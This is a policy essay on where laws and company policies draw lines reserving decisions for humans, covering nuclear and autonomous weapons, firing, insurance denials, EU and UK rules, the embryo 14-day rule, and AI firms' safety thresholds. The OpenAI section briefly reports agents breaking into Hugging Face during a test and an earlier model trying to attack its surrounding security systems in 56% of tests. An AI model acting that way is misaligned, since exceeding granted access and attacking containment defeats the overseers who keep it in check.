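A cap of 30 is easier to defend because it does better than 20 if losses have fallen by 25% or 15%, and no worse if they have not fallen at all. The agency could therefore raise its cap to 30 now and leave any further increase to the next review. It should also record that somebody will then argue that the agency has moved the line before and can safely move it again. Because the agency can predict that argument today, it will not be a new reason in five years.

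## Which decisions are reserved for humans today, and how exact are the lines?

The rules governments had adopted or were negotiating by late 2026 look different from the agency's cap of 20 classes. Some name a kind of decision a person must make, such as using a nuclear weapon or firing a worker. Others let organisations use AI for a decision if a person can check, approve or reverse the result.

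| Rule | Form | Status in late 2026 | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons | Reserved domain | Political statement, not binding | Nobody |
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | Might reserve some targeting decisions | No rule yet | Nobody |
| California's law on firing and discipline | Reserved domain with a sign-off rule inside it | Signed, takes effect in July 2027 | Labor commissioner, attorney general, local prosecutors |
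| State laws on health-insurance denials | Reserved domain | In force in California, Texas and Arizona, among others | State insurance and health-plan regulators |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Duty to make oversight possible, plus a two-person sign-off for some uses | Law, but its duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | National market surveillance authorities |
| GDPR (EU data protection law), Article 22 | Limit on decisions with no human involvement | In application since 2018 | Data protection authorities and courts |

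### Nuclear weapons

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point.

A system that could launch a weapon without any person's order would plainly cross this line. It is harder to classify a system that wrongly detects an attack and gives a president a few minutes to approve the response it recommends. The president would still make the decision, but with almost no independent way to judge the recommendation. The line is unclear in such cases because "control" could mean several things, even though "nuclear" is exact enough for officials to tell which weapons it covers.

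American law is slightly more specific. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 (reproduced in CustomsMobile's unofficial copy of the US Code) sets a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. The advocacy group Encode, which helped to develop the provision, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the section allows AI in early warning and strategic communications but keeps final authorisation with people.

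The policy therefore protects only the last step. A government could, one task at a time, let AI systems detect launches, judge whether they are real and draw up the options, and still comply. The agency's plan to keep "some final decisions" human had the same weakness. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute sees something like this happening. In her view, cited in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, the 2024 principle was an important point of agreement, even as both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

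Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the American reasons for the statement at a briefing that the White House published as *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI, but he argued that two nuclear powers had to "start somewhere" and build from basic principles. He saw the statement as the start of a series of agreements, each going further than the last, and did not present it as a stopping point in a series of delegations. He also admitted that he had no assurance that the next administration would keep to it.

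Donald Trump's administration has since discussed the subject with China in broader and less exact terms. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* compares the two governments' accounts of the September 2026 summit in Washington. The Chinese account included a general statement that AI must stay under human control, while the American one announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither arrangement has any means of enforcement or verification.

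Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying, in one sentence, that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first limit is broader and would bar a drone from choosing even a single truck to attack without human involvement. The second might allow it, depending on what counts as major. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports only Xi's call to ensure that AI always remains under human control. More than a week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would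 work.

China, Russia and the United States also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that day. They repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but the full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI.

The choice of domain is partly arbitrary too. A cyberattack that disabled a rival's nuclear command system might start the same war as a launch, but the 2024 statement does not cover it. The Straits Times describes a proposal by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution that only humans should be able to initiate such AI-enabled attacks. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" so that they cannot use the same term to justify different levels of autonomy.

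Attempts to write a firmer rule have made little progress. *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence* (Congress Docket) would forbid the US Defense Department to use AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it isn't law. Section 1638 became law as part of an annual defence act, and the next such act is stalled. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in July 2026 over the war with Iran. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces expired in February 2026 without a successor. Even so, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI may have better prospects in the nuclear domain than elsewhere.

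### Autonomous weapons

Countries have spent more than a decade discussing weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A review conference ended there on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

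The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a rule. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but major military powers including the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. International humanitarian law still applies to autonomous weapons, so commanders who use them must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm.

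Any future rule would have to specify which human decision it protects. A person still switches on an autonomous weapon, but News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that this person may not know which target the weapon will strike, or when and where. A government could therefore claim that a human decided to attack, while critics could reply that the human decided only to let the weapon search for a target.

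The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on targeting people is more exact than a demand for meaningful control, because inspectors could check what kind of target a weapon is designed to recognise. But the line is awkwardly placed, because this ban would not cover a weapon designed to recognise armoured vehicles, which usually have people inside.

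Supporters of a treaty mostly cite the difficulty of predicting what these weapons will do, the protection of civilians and the need to hold someone accountable. The UN human rights office adds that such weapons could spread to armed groups and criminals. These objections concern particular weapons and their uses, and would still apply if no army made its weapons any more autonomous.

### Firing a worker

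The most recent line to become law is California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* describes its two main rules. An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer "primarily relies" on such a system, a person must corroborate its output, using the same data or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. The employer may not use output it cannot corroborate.

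Suppose software reads a company's timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent, an example from National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*. If the company dismisses her without anyone looking at the case, it breaks the law. If a reviewer opens her file and finds that she was on protected leave, the company can't use the flag against her. (That article gives January 2027 as the law's starting date, but the journal's other accounts give July 1, 2027.)

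The law is hard to apply when a manager reads the software's flag on an employee, glances at an old performance review and then dismisses her. If the company relied primarily on the software, it must also give her a written notice and, if she asks, a description of the data. But the law does not define "primarily relies", and the National Law Review predicts litigation over it. Employers have an incentive to describe the software as one factor among several.

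Political bargaining partly determined which decisions are covered. Newsom vetoed an earlier version in 2025, objecting in a letter to legislators that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on businesses using "the most innocuous tools". *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that Newsom also wanted to see first how well forthcoming privacy regulations worked. The vetoed bill reached almost every employment decision, including hiring and promotion, and covered independent contractors as well as employees, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

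The veto only partly explains the boundary. According to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*, the earlier bill's ban on relying "solely" on software also applied only to discipline and termination. That bill reached further largely through its notices and other duties. The proposal always centred on dismissal, understandably, because losing a job usually hurts more than not getting one. But SB 947 protects an employee whom software would reprimand and not an applicant whom it turns down for every job in her town.

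Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote both bills, argues in ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* that AI systems are prone to errors, bias and misjudgement, and that AI must remain a tool that humans control, "not the other way around". He seems to want to avoid a final state in which AI controls humans, but he doesn't say that workplaces are moving towards it in steps too small to notice, or that drawing a line at dismissal would stop them.

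### Refusing to pay for treatment

Several US states prohibit health insurers from letting software make the decision to deny care. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, an AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may determine medical necessity, and they must first consider the patient's own history. In Arizona, the insurer's medical director must personally review any denial based on medical necessity and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

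Texas uses stricter wording. Its 2025 law forbids firms that review claims from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". A doctor in Arizona who reads a software recommendation, looks at the patient's records and agrees has probably complied with the law there. In Texas, the reviewer may have broken the law if the recommendation helped to determine a refusal, even if a doctor signed the letter. Texas still allows software for administrative support and fraud detection.

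Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the California law, argued that an algorithm cannot fully understand a patient's history and needs. That is a reason to involve a doctor in approvals as well as denials, since an insurer can approve an operation that a patient would be better off without. Arizona's requirement covers only denials. Legislators could defend this because a patient whose insurer wrongly approves treatment still has her own doctor to advise her, whereas a patient who is denied coverage and cannot pay may get no treatment. This is a good reason to draw the line near denials, but it doesn't settle every case. A three-week delay can do as much harm as a refusal, and California's law covers delays while others may not.

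California has added a similar rule for hospitals and clinics. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that AB 1979 bars them from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, but allows AI to advise.

### Two people for a face

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many of those used in hiring, credit, education, policing and migration. An overseer must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Oversight measures must be in proportion to the risk.

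Most of this is a standard, and Article 14 as a whole does not require a human in the loop. Under it, a bank could let a high-risk system decide thousands of loan applications without a person reviewing each one, provided its staff could intervene effectively. Other laws might prohibit this. To show a breach of Article 14, an inspector would have to argue about what "effectively" requires for that system in that setting.

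One paragraph, on remote biometric identification, is much more exact. This is when software, for example, compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with suitable competence, training and authority have separately verified it. A security firm that detains someone after only one operator has verified the match breaks this rule, however careful the operator was.

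The Act's preamble explains that a false match can have serious consequences for the person concerned. That is a reason for extra checking, but the drafters don't explain why they chose two people over three. Suppose that each checker, working independently, misses one false match in ten. On average, one checker would let through 10 of 100 false matches, two would let through 1, and three would let through 0.1. The second checker prevents nine mistakes and the third prevents fewer than one, so there is some case for stopping at two. That case depends on the invented error rate and on the checkers being independent, which is doubtful when both look at the same blurred photograph.

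The two-person check also has large exceptions. National or EU lawmakers may drop it for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas could deprive someone of their liberty.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists by name, including biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028, for AI built into products such as machinery. National authorities will then be able to fine firms up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large firm.

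### Decisions "based solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is older and broader. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble's examples are an automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. A firm may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the result. Britain inherited the article and has since relaxed its own version.

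The article's scope depends almost entirely on the word "solely". Read literally, it would let a firm escape the article by paying someone to click "approve". European data protection authorities ruled this out in guidance that requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to do more than make a token gesture. Reviewers who meet these requirements may still not really make the decision.

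In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the article in another direction. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that predicted whether people would repay, and a bank used them to decide on loans. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions itself. The court held that producing the score already counted as an automated decision if the bank drew "strongly" on it. The judges moved the line by changing what the word "solely" applied to, although the word itself had been in place since 2018.

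The European Commission explained the drafters' reasons in 1992, while it was preparing the directive that contained an earlier version of the article. It worried that as software became more sophisticated, its results would look objective and incontrovertible, and that human decision-makers would give them too much weight and abdicate their responsibility. Of all the reasons given for these rules, this comes closest to the self-torturer's problem, because it describes people surrendering their judgement without ever deciding to. A limit on *solely* automated decisions does little to prevent this, because an official who abdicates in this way is still formally involved.

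### Single decisions and running totals

Each of these rules applies to a single decision, system or kind of use, and none limits how much an institution may delegate in total. The closest are the limits on the duration, area and scale of autonomous weapons' use that the Red Cross has proposed since 2021. But those limits are meant to let a person judge a particular attack, and an army could comply with them while making every weapon it owned autonomous.

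A reserved domain sets an indirect ceiling, because an institution can't delegate the decisions inside it. The ceiling may be too high to help. Suppose a statute reserves ten of the agency's 100 classes. If the agency delegates the other 90, it loses 162 units in total, for a net result of −72. That is better than the −100 it would get from delegating all 100, but far worse than delegating nothing. To keep the agency to between 18 and 32 delegated classes, legislators would have to reserve between 68 and 82, and no legislature has tried anything on that scale.

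A sign-off rule doesn't limit how much an employer delegates to software. An employer that corroborates every dismissal may also use software to write rotas, rate performance, set bonuses and decide whom to promote. ITPro cites an OECD survey in which 90% of the American managers polled had at least one tool for algorithmic management, against 79% across Europe and 40% in Japan. SB 947 may change how those managers dismiss people, but not how much else they delegate.

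So these rules are weak evidence that governments have accepted the philosophers' case for stopping partway through a series. Their drafters mostly argue that a person must be involved in a particular decision because it is too serious or AI is too unreliable at it. That argument applies even when the decision isn't part of a series. Letting software launch a nuclear weapon would be a terrible idea even if nothing else were ever delegated, unlike a single step up the self-torturer's dial.

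As with the agency's coarse plan, the difference matters when AI systems improve. More accurate software would weaken the argument that humans should decide dismissals because software makes mistakes, but not the argument that making these decisions keeps managers able to judge people's work. Legislators who want to rely on the second argument would have to say so, since none of the reasons they have given for these laws depends on it.

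They would also need somebody to keep count. Each of California's notices discloses a single case to the worker concerned. The AI Act offers a better starting point, because public authorities will have to record in an EU database their use of most of the high-risk systems the Act lists. Officials could use those entries to count the kinds of decision a ministry had begun to share with AI, although the Act sets no maximum.

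## What happened to such lines when keeping them became costly?

An institution can have good reasons to keep a line whose exact position is arbitrary. The invented agency can't show whether real institutions keep such lines when that means giving something up, but four real cases offer some evidence. The oldest concerns embryo research, not AI.

| Line | Who drew it | Why there | When keeping it began to cost something | Main pressure | Position in late 2026 |
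|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day limit on embryo research | A British committee, then Parliament | Easy to count, and just before an important biological change | About 2016 | Hope of medical benefits | Still law in Britain, with proposals to double it |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | The company | Levels at which its models would become dangerous | The company expected high costs at the next levels | Competition, with little regulation | Dropped in February 2026 |
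| OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold | The company | A model able to attack well-defended systems unaided | August 2026 | Demand for a more capable model | Crossed, and the model is on release with safeguards |
| UK limit on solely automated decisions | EU legislators | Serious decisions with no real human involvement | 2018, when it took effect | Hope of innovation | Relaxed since February 2026 |

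### Fourteen days

In 1984, six years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory for research. Parliament made the limit law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it.

The committee had biological reasons for a limit of roughly 14 days. That is just before the embryo forms its "primitive streak", a band of cells that marks out the future body, according to Bristows' *Human embryo research*. The central nervous system starts to develop only after this stage, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2021). But a limit of 13 days would have met both concerns as well. Warnock freely admitted that the number was arbitrary, but denied that the committee "drew it out of a hat", according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish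 the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026). She wanted a limit that was easy to enforce, and "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records".

The law also contains a second, less arbitrary limit. According to Britain's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), research must stop when the primitive streak appears, if that happens before day 14. Somebody has to look at the embryo to apply this test, whereas an inspector can check the 14-day limit from a logbook.

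For about 25 years, the 14-day limit on embryo research hardly restricted researchers. IBTimes UK's *UK Scientists Advocate for Comprehensive Review of 14-Day Rule on Embryo Research* says the limit was "largely theoretical" in 1990 because no laboratory could keep an embryo developing for more than a few days. Those years are therefore no evidence that scientists would respect the limit once they could gain by exceeding it.

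That changed in 2016, when two research teams reported growing human embryos for nearly two weeks and stopping because of the rule. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, held a workshop on the limit that year, and Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views* describes the resulting papers. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing embryos past 14 days from its list of prohibited research. It called for public discussion and said that, where the public and the law supported longer experiments, a specialist body could consider whether a particular project justified them. Its guidelines are not law, so British researchers still had to stop at 14 days.

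The Nuffield Council on Bioethics observes that laboratories can now keep embryos going past day 14 but destroy them on that day because the law requires it. Supporters of a longer limit hope to learn why many pregnancies fail early. Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* lists preventing heart defects and spina bifida as another possible benefit.

The HFEA considered the case for extending the 14-day limit in November 2024 and now recommends an extension. It acknowledged that some people oppose all embryo research, while others accept it but want scientists to make better use of the first 14 days before asking for more. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that supports the extension, replies to the second group that the limit discourages scientists from starting projects that come anywhere near day 14, so a longer limit would help research on earlier stages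 too. If this is right, the rule also deters some research that it allows, because people who fear breaching a bright line may keep well away from it.

Campaigners mostly want 28 days, which would also be a clear limit. Nobody seems to be asking for 15, although the self-torturer's reasoning would suggest it, since one more day would make little moral difference. An extra day would also be of little use to researchers, who want to study the whole next stage of development. Legislators will therefore have to judge a large change as a whole, which will make it easier to see what they would be giving up.

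Dutch lawmakers have loosened a different restriction on embryo research but kept the 14-day limit. On November 10, 2026, the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research, Darroch (2026) reports in *Senators back plan to cultivate embryos for scientific research*. Until then, they could use only embryos left over from fertility treatment. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) explains that these were already too developed for scientists to observe the first moments after fertilisation. The new law still forbids keeping any such embryo beyond 14 days or implanting it in a womb. It also doesn't permit heritable genetic changes, though opponents warned that the change in the law could open the way to "designer babies".

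Even with a precise number, people still argue about what it applies to. Scientists can now build models of early embryos from stem cells, and British rules on embryo research don't cover them. The Nuffield Council fears that treating these models as embryos would be disproportionate and discourage useful work, and says a similar legal interpretation has effectively halted such research in Australia. It wants separate rules for the models, including a ban on implanting them. An agency with a cap on delegation would face a similar problem if it wasn't clear whether using a supplier's product counted as handing over a decision.

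### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out the safeguards that the company would need at each level of dangerous capability. For example, a model that could help people make biological weapons would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. Under the original terms, as summarised in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outstripped its ability to follow its safety procedures.

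The third version, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety targets, which it calls "public goals" rather than "hard commitments" (Anthropic, 2026). It also separates what it intends to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Every three to six months it must publish a report on the risks of its models and any gap between its own safeguards and its recommendations for the industry. In some circumstances outside experts must review the report.

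Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, it often could not tell whether a model had reached a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, governments had acted more slowly than it hoped and had turned their attention to competitiveness. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting AI models from theft, which describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

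Keeping the pledge had not yet become very expensive. Anthropic had introduced the safeguards for its third level in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost. It changed the policy before reaching the later levels, which it had left largely undefined. It could have defined them to make compliance easy, but said this would undermine the policy's intended spirit.

Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". A board member defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Odysseus did.

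Anthropic's argument went beyond its own commercial interests to the claim that a pause by one company could make the public less safe. If one developer paused and others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", it wrote in a passage that Shapero (2026) quotes in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. The argument is plausible if rivals would carry on, and weaker if a pause by a leading company would lead governments or customers to demand one from the others. No leading company had paused for this reason, so it was untested how others would respond.

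In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some of them have concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. He asks, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version, so its example may also have encouraged other companies to make such commitments.

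It is a close question whether the company had a new reason under Quinn's principle about foreseen facts. In 2023 it recognised that it might be unable to meet the later requirements alone, and it hoped that governments would be coordinating safeguards by then. The existence of rivals was therefore not news in 2026. The slow response of governments was closer to news, but a cautious planner would have allowed for it. If the company had pledged to pause only if its main competitors also paused, the pledge would have sounded weaker, but people would have known what to expect.

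Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the uncertain thresholds played a smaller part than it might seem. The uncertainty mainly weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to take the same precautions. A British embryologist needs only a rival's records to show that the rival has broken the 14-day rule, but Anthropic had no comparable way to show that somebody's model had become dangerous.

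### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy on severe risks from its models. Under the framework, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes it, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

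Somebody has to decide how many systems count as "many" in these definitions and how good their protection must be. OpenAI needed several weeks to decide whether its model GPT-6 Astra was Critical. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra was Critical. In expert tests, the model had found flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that no model had received this rating before.

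The threshold did not prohibit a Critical model. OpenAI's account of what it required can be set beside what the company did.

| Requirement for a Critical model | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards during development | It paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller projects under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run on August 28 |
| Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release | It trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, added monitoring, limited access to the most advanced cyber functions, and released the model on September 3 |

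The pause had more than one cause. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI afterwards stopped some training to make its own systems more secure. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen its safeguards. The threshold alone might not have caused the same delay.

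OpenAI published some evidence that the safeguards worked. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests from people trying to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another, OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But Astra still failed to refuse about one disallowed request in twelve, which leaves OpenAI's other protections to stop the misuse. The words "sufficiently minimize" set no threshold, so the company had to judge for itself whether that was good enough.

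OpenAI evidently went ahead because of the model's value. It stressed that Astra could help defenders find and repair weaknesses, and its *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the company's most capable broadly deployed model. OpenAI did not cite competition the way Anthropic had, though any company with close rivals has a motive to avoid a long delay.

The line worked as a checkpoint, and OpenAI followed the procedure by its own account, so this is not a clear case of a company ignoring its line. If the agency with 100 classes of decision had a checkpoint instead of a cap of 20, its managers might be satisfied with the safeguards eighty times in a row and end up delegating all 100. OpenAI was better placed than those managers because its tests could detect a difference between models. But a checkpoint gives less protection than a cap against losses that nobody can detect, because the people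 who want to continue also decide whether to stop.

### The UK changes the default

Britain inherited Article 22 of the GDPR, which Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* describes as largely prohibiting solely automated decisions with serious effects on people. Parliament replaced the article in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, and the new rules took effect on February 5, 2026.

A firm can now let software alone make such a decision without relying on one of the old exceptions, provided it offers four safeguards. It must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A letting agency whose software rejects a tenant because of her income no longer needs her consent, but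 it has to let her ask a person to look at the case.

The old restriction now applies mainly to sensitive information, such as data about health, ethnicity or political opinions. If the letting agency's software also used the tenant's medical history, the agency would generally need her explicit consent or a legal basis that meets further conditions.

Parliament responded to doubts about where the line was by changing the rules for decisions beyond it, rather than by moving the line a little. The new law still distinguishes decisions with meaningful human involvement from those without it, and significant decisions from trivial ones. Firms usually could not make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement before, but now they may if they follow the rules for such decisions.

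Those boundaries may move later, and more easily, because ministers can issue regulations that specify when human involvement is meaningful and which decisions are significant. Parliament has to approve the regulations but doesn't need to pass a new act. The intelligence services already have a different test, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. An officer who could intervene but never does could therefore be enough to keep a decision from counting as entirely automated, though she might not count as meaningfully involved under the general test.

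Slaughter and May's *New AI law* (2025) describes the provisions as part of an attempt to make the law more favourable to innovation. That is a reason to allow more automation, not an objection that the word "solely" drew an arbitrary line. It seems the original drafters could have foreseen this benefit, because firms automate decisions largely to save time and money, but later lawmakers were free to weigh it differently and may have done so. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* calls these and related reforms the most material departure from EU data protection law since Brexit, so firms in the UK and the EU now face different rules.

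### Did arbitrary placement bring the lines down?

The 14-day limit has lasted more than 35 years, which suggests that a line can survive without a reason for its exact number. Its chief author said openly that the number was arbitrary, and opponents have dismissed it as a political compromise, according to the bioethicist Sophia McCully, quoted by Genetic Literacy Project. Serious pressure to change the limit came only when laboratories could reach it, and the people who now want to extend it mostly talk about what they could learn.

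Arbitrary placement may still make a line easier to move once it is under pressure. Defenders of the 14-day limit can't cite anything decisive about day 15, so they have to rely on the value of a stable limit or on general objections to embryo research. Those general objections may have helped preserve the rule, because people who oppose all embryo research would resist extending the limit wherever it was set.

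Competition best explains what happened to Anthropic's pledge. The company's rivals had not committed to stop at the same point, whereas the 14-day limit applies in many of the countries where a British scientist's competitors work. But sharing a rule with other countries doesn't guarantee that a country will keep it. Britain relaxed its limit on automated decisions while the EU kept its own.

Enforcement also affected who could change a line. Anthropic could drop its pledge, and OpenAI could decide that its safeguards were good enough, without anyone else's permission. An embryologist who wants to keep an embryo for a fifteenth day has to persuade Parliament first. The limit on automated decisions was also in a statute and had a regulator to enforce it, but enforcing a law against firms doesn't prevent legislators from changing it.

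Four cases are too few to separate these causes. Unlike the other three lines, the 14-day limit is easy to count, applies to something many people find morally troubling, and for most of its history required giving up almost nothing. Any of these differences might explain why it has lasted. The cases also drew attention because somebody challenged or crossed the lines, so they leave out limits that institutions kept without dispute or quietly forgot. None of the four lines capped the total number of decisions an institution could delegate. A change is also not always a failure, since Parliament may have been right to allow more automation and may one day be right to extend the 14-day limit to 28 days.

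Isolating the effect of arbitrary placement would require two lines that came under the same pressure, one with a good reason for its exact place and one without. The Dutch law comes closest. Senators gave up a rule based on a moral distinction between using spare embryos and creating new ones, but kept the arbitrary 14-day limit. Even these two lines were not under the same pressure, because scientists wanted to study the first hours and days after fertilisation, which the 14-day limit allowed.

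## Does requiring a human in the loop keep the decision with a human?

A rule requiring human sign-off can lose its effect while its wording stays the same. If an agency's officials approve whatever its AI systems recommend, the systems are in effect making the decisions, even with a human in the loop. This is harder to see than Parliament's relaxation of Britain's limit on automated decisions, which anyone could read in the new law.

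### Formal and real authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss can overrule any proposal from her subordinate, but she gains by doing so only if she knows enough to find a better one. If she doesn't, she usually does best to approve the proposal, because her own choice might turn out worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

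Suppose the right decision about a licence is worth 100 units to an official and a wrong one is worth nothing. An AI system proposes the right decision 60% of the time, and she can always find it herself by studying the file. Studying the file therefore raises her expected result from 60 units to 100, and she should do it if she counts the effort as a loss of less than 40 units. With a system that is right 95% of the time, studying the file gains her only 5 units, so if she counts the effort as a loss of 10, she should sign without studying it.

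In Aghion and Tirole's notation, the gain from checking is (1 − αe)B, where B is the value of the boss's preferred option, e is the chance that the subordinate has found something to propose, and α is the fraction of B that she can expect from his proposal. As α and e rise, she has less reason to check. A reviewer who stops reviewing may therefore be neither lazy nor gullible, and more accurate AI systems can weaken review even if the rule stays the same. The official in the example loses little on any one licence. But if the agency required her signature to keep its staff able to make these decisions themselves, her calculation leaves out the erosion of that ability.

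Workload has a similar effect. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss with more subordinates does no more checking in total, and if their number doubles, the chance that she is well informed about any one proposal falls by at least half. She also investigates less thoroughly when a decision is urgent. Aghion and Tirole see an advantage in this, because subordinates show more initiative when they expect less interference. In their model, the best-run organisation always overloads the boss. An agency that cares mainly about output may therefore not want to give its reviewers more time.

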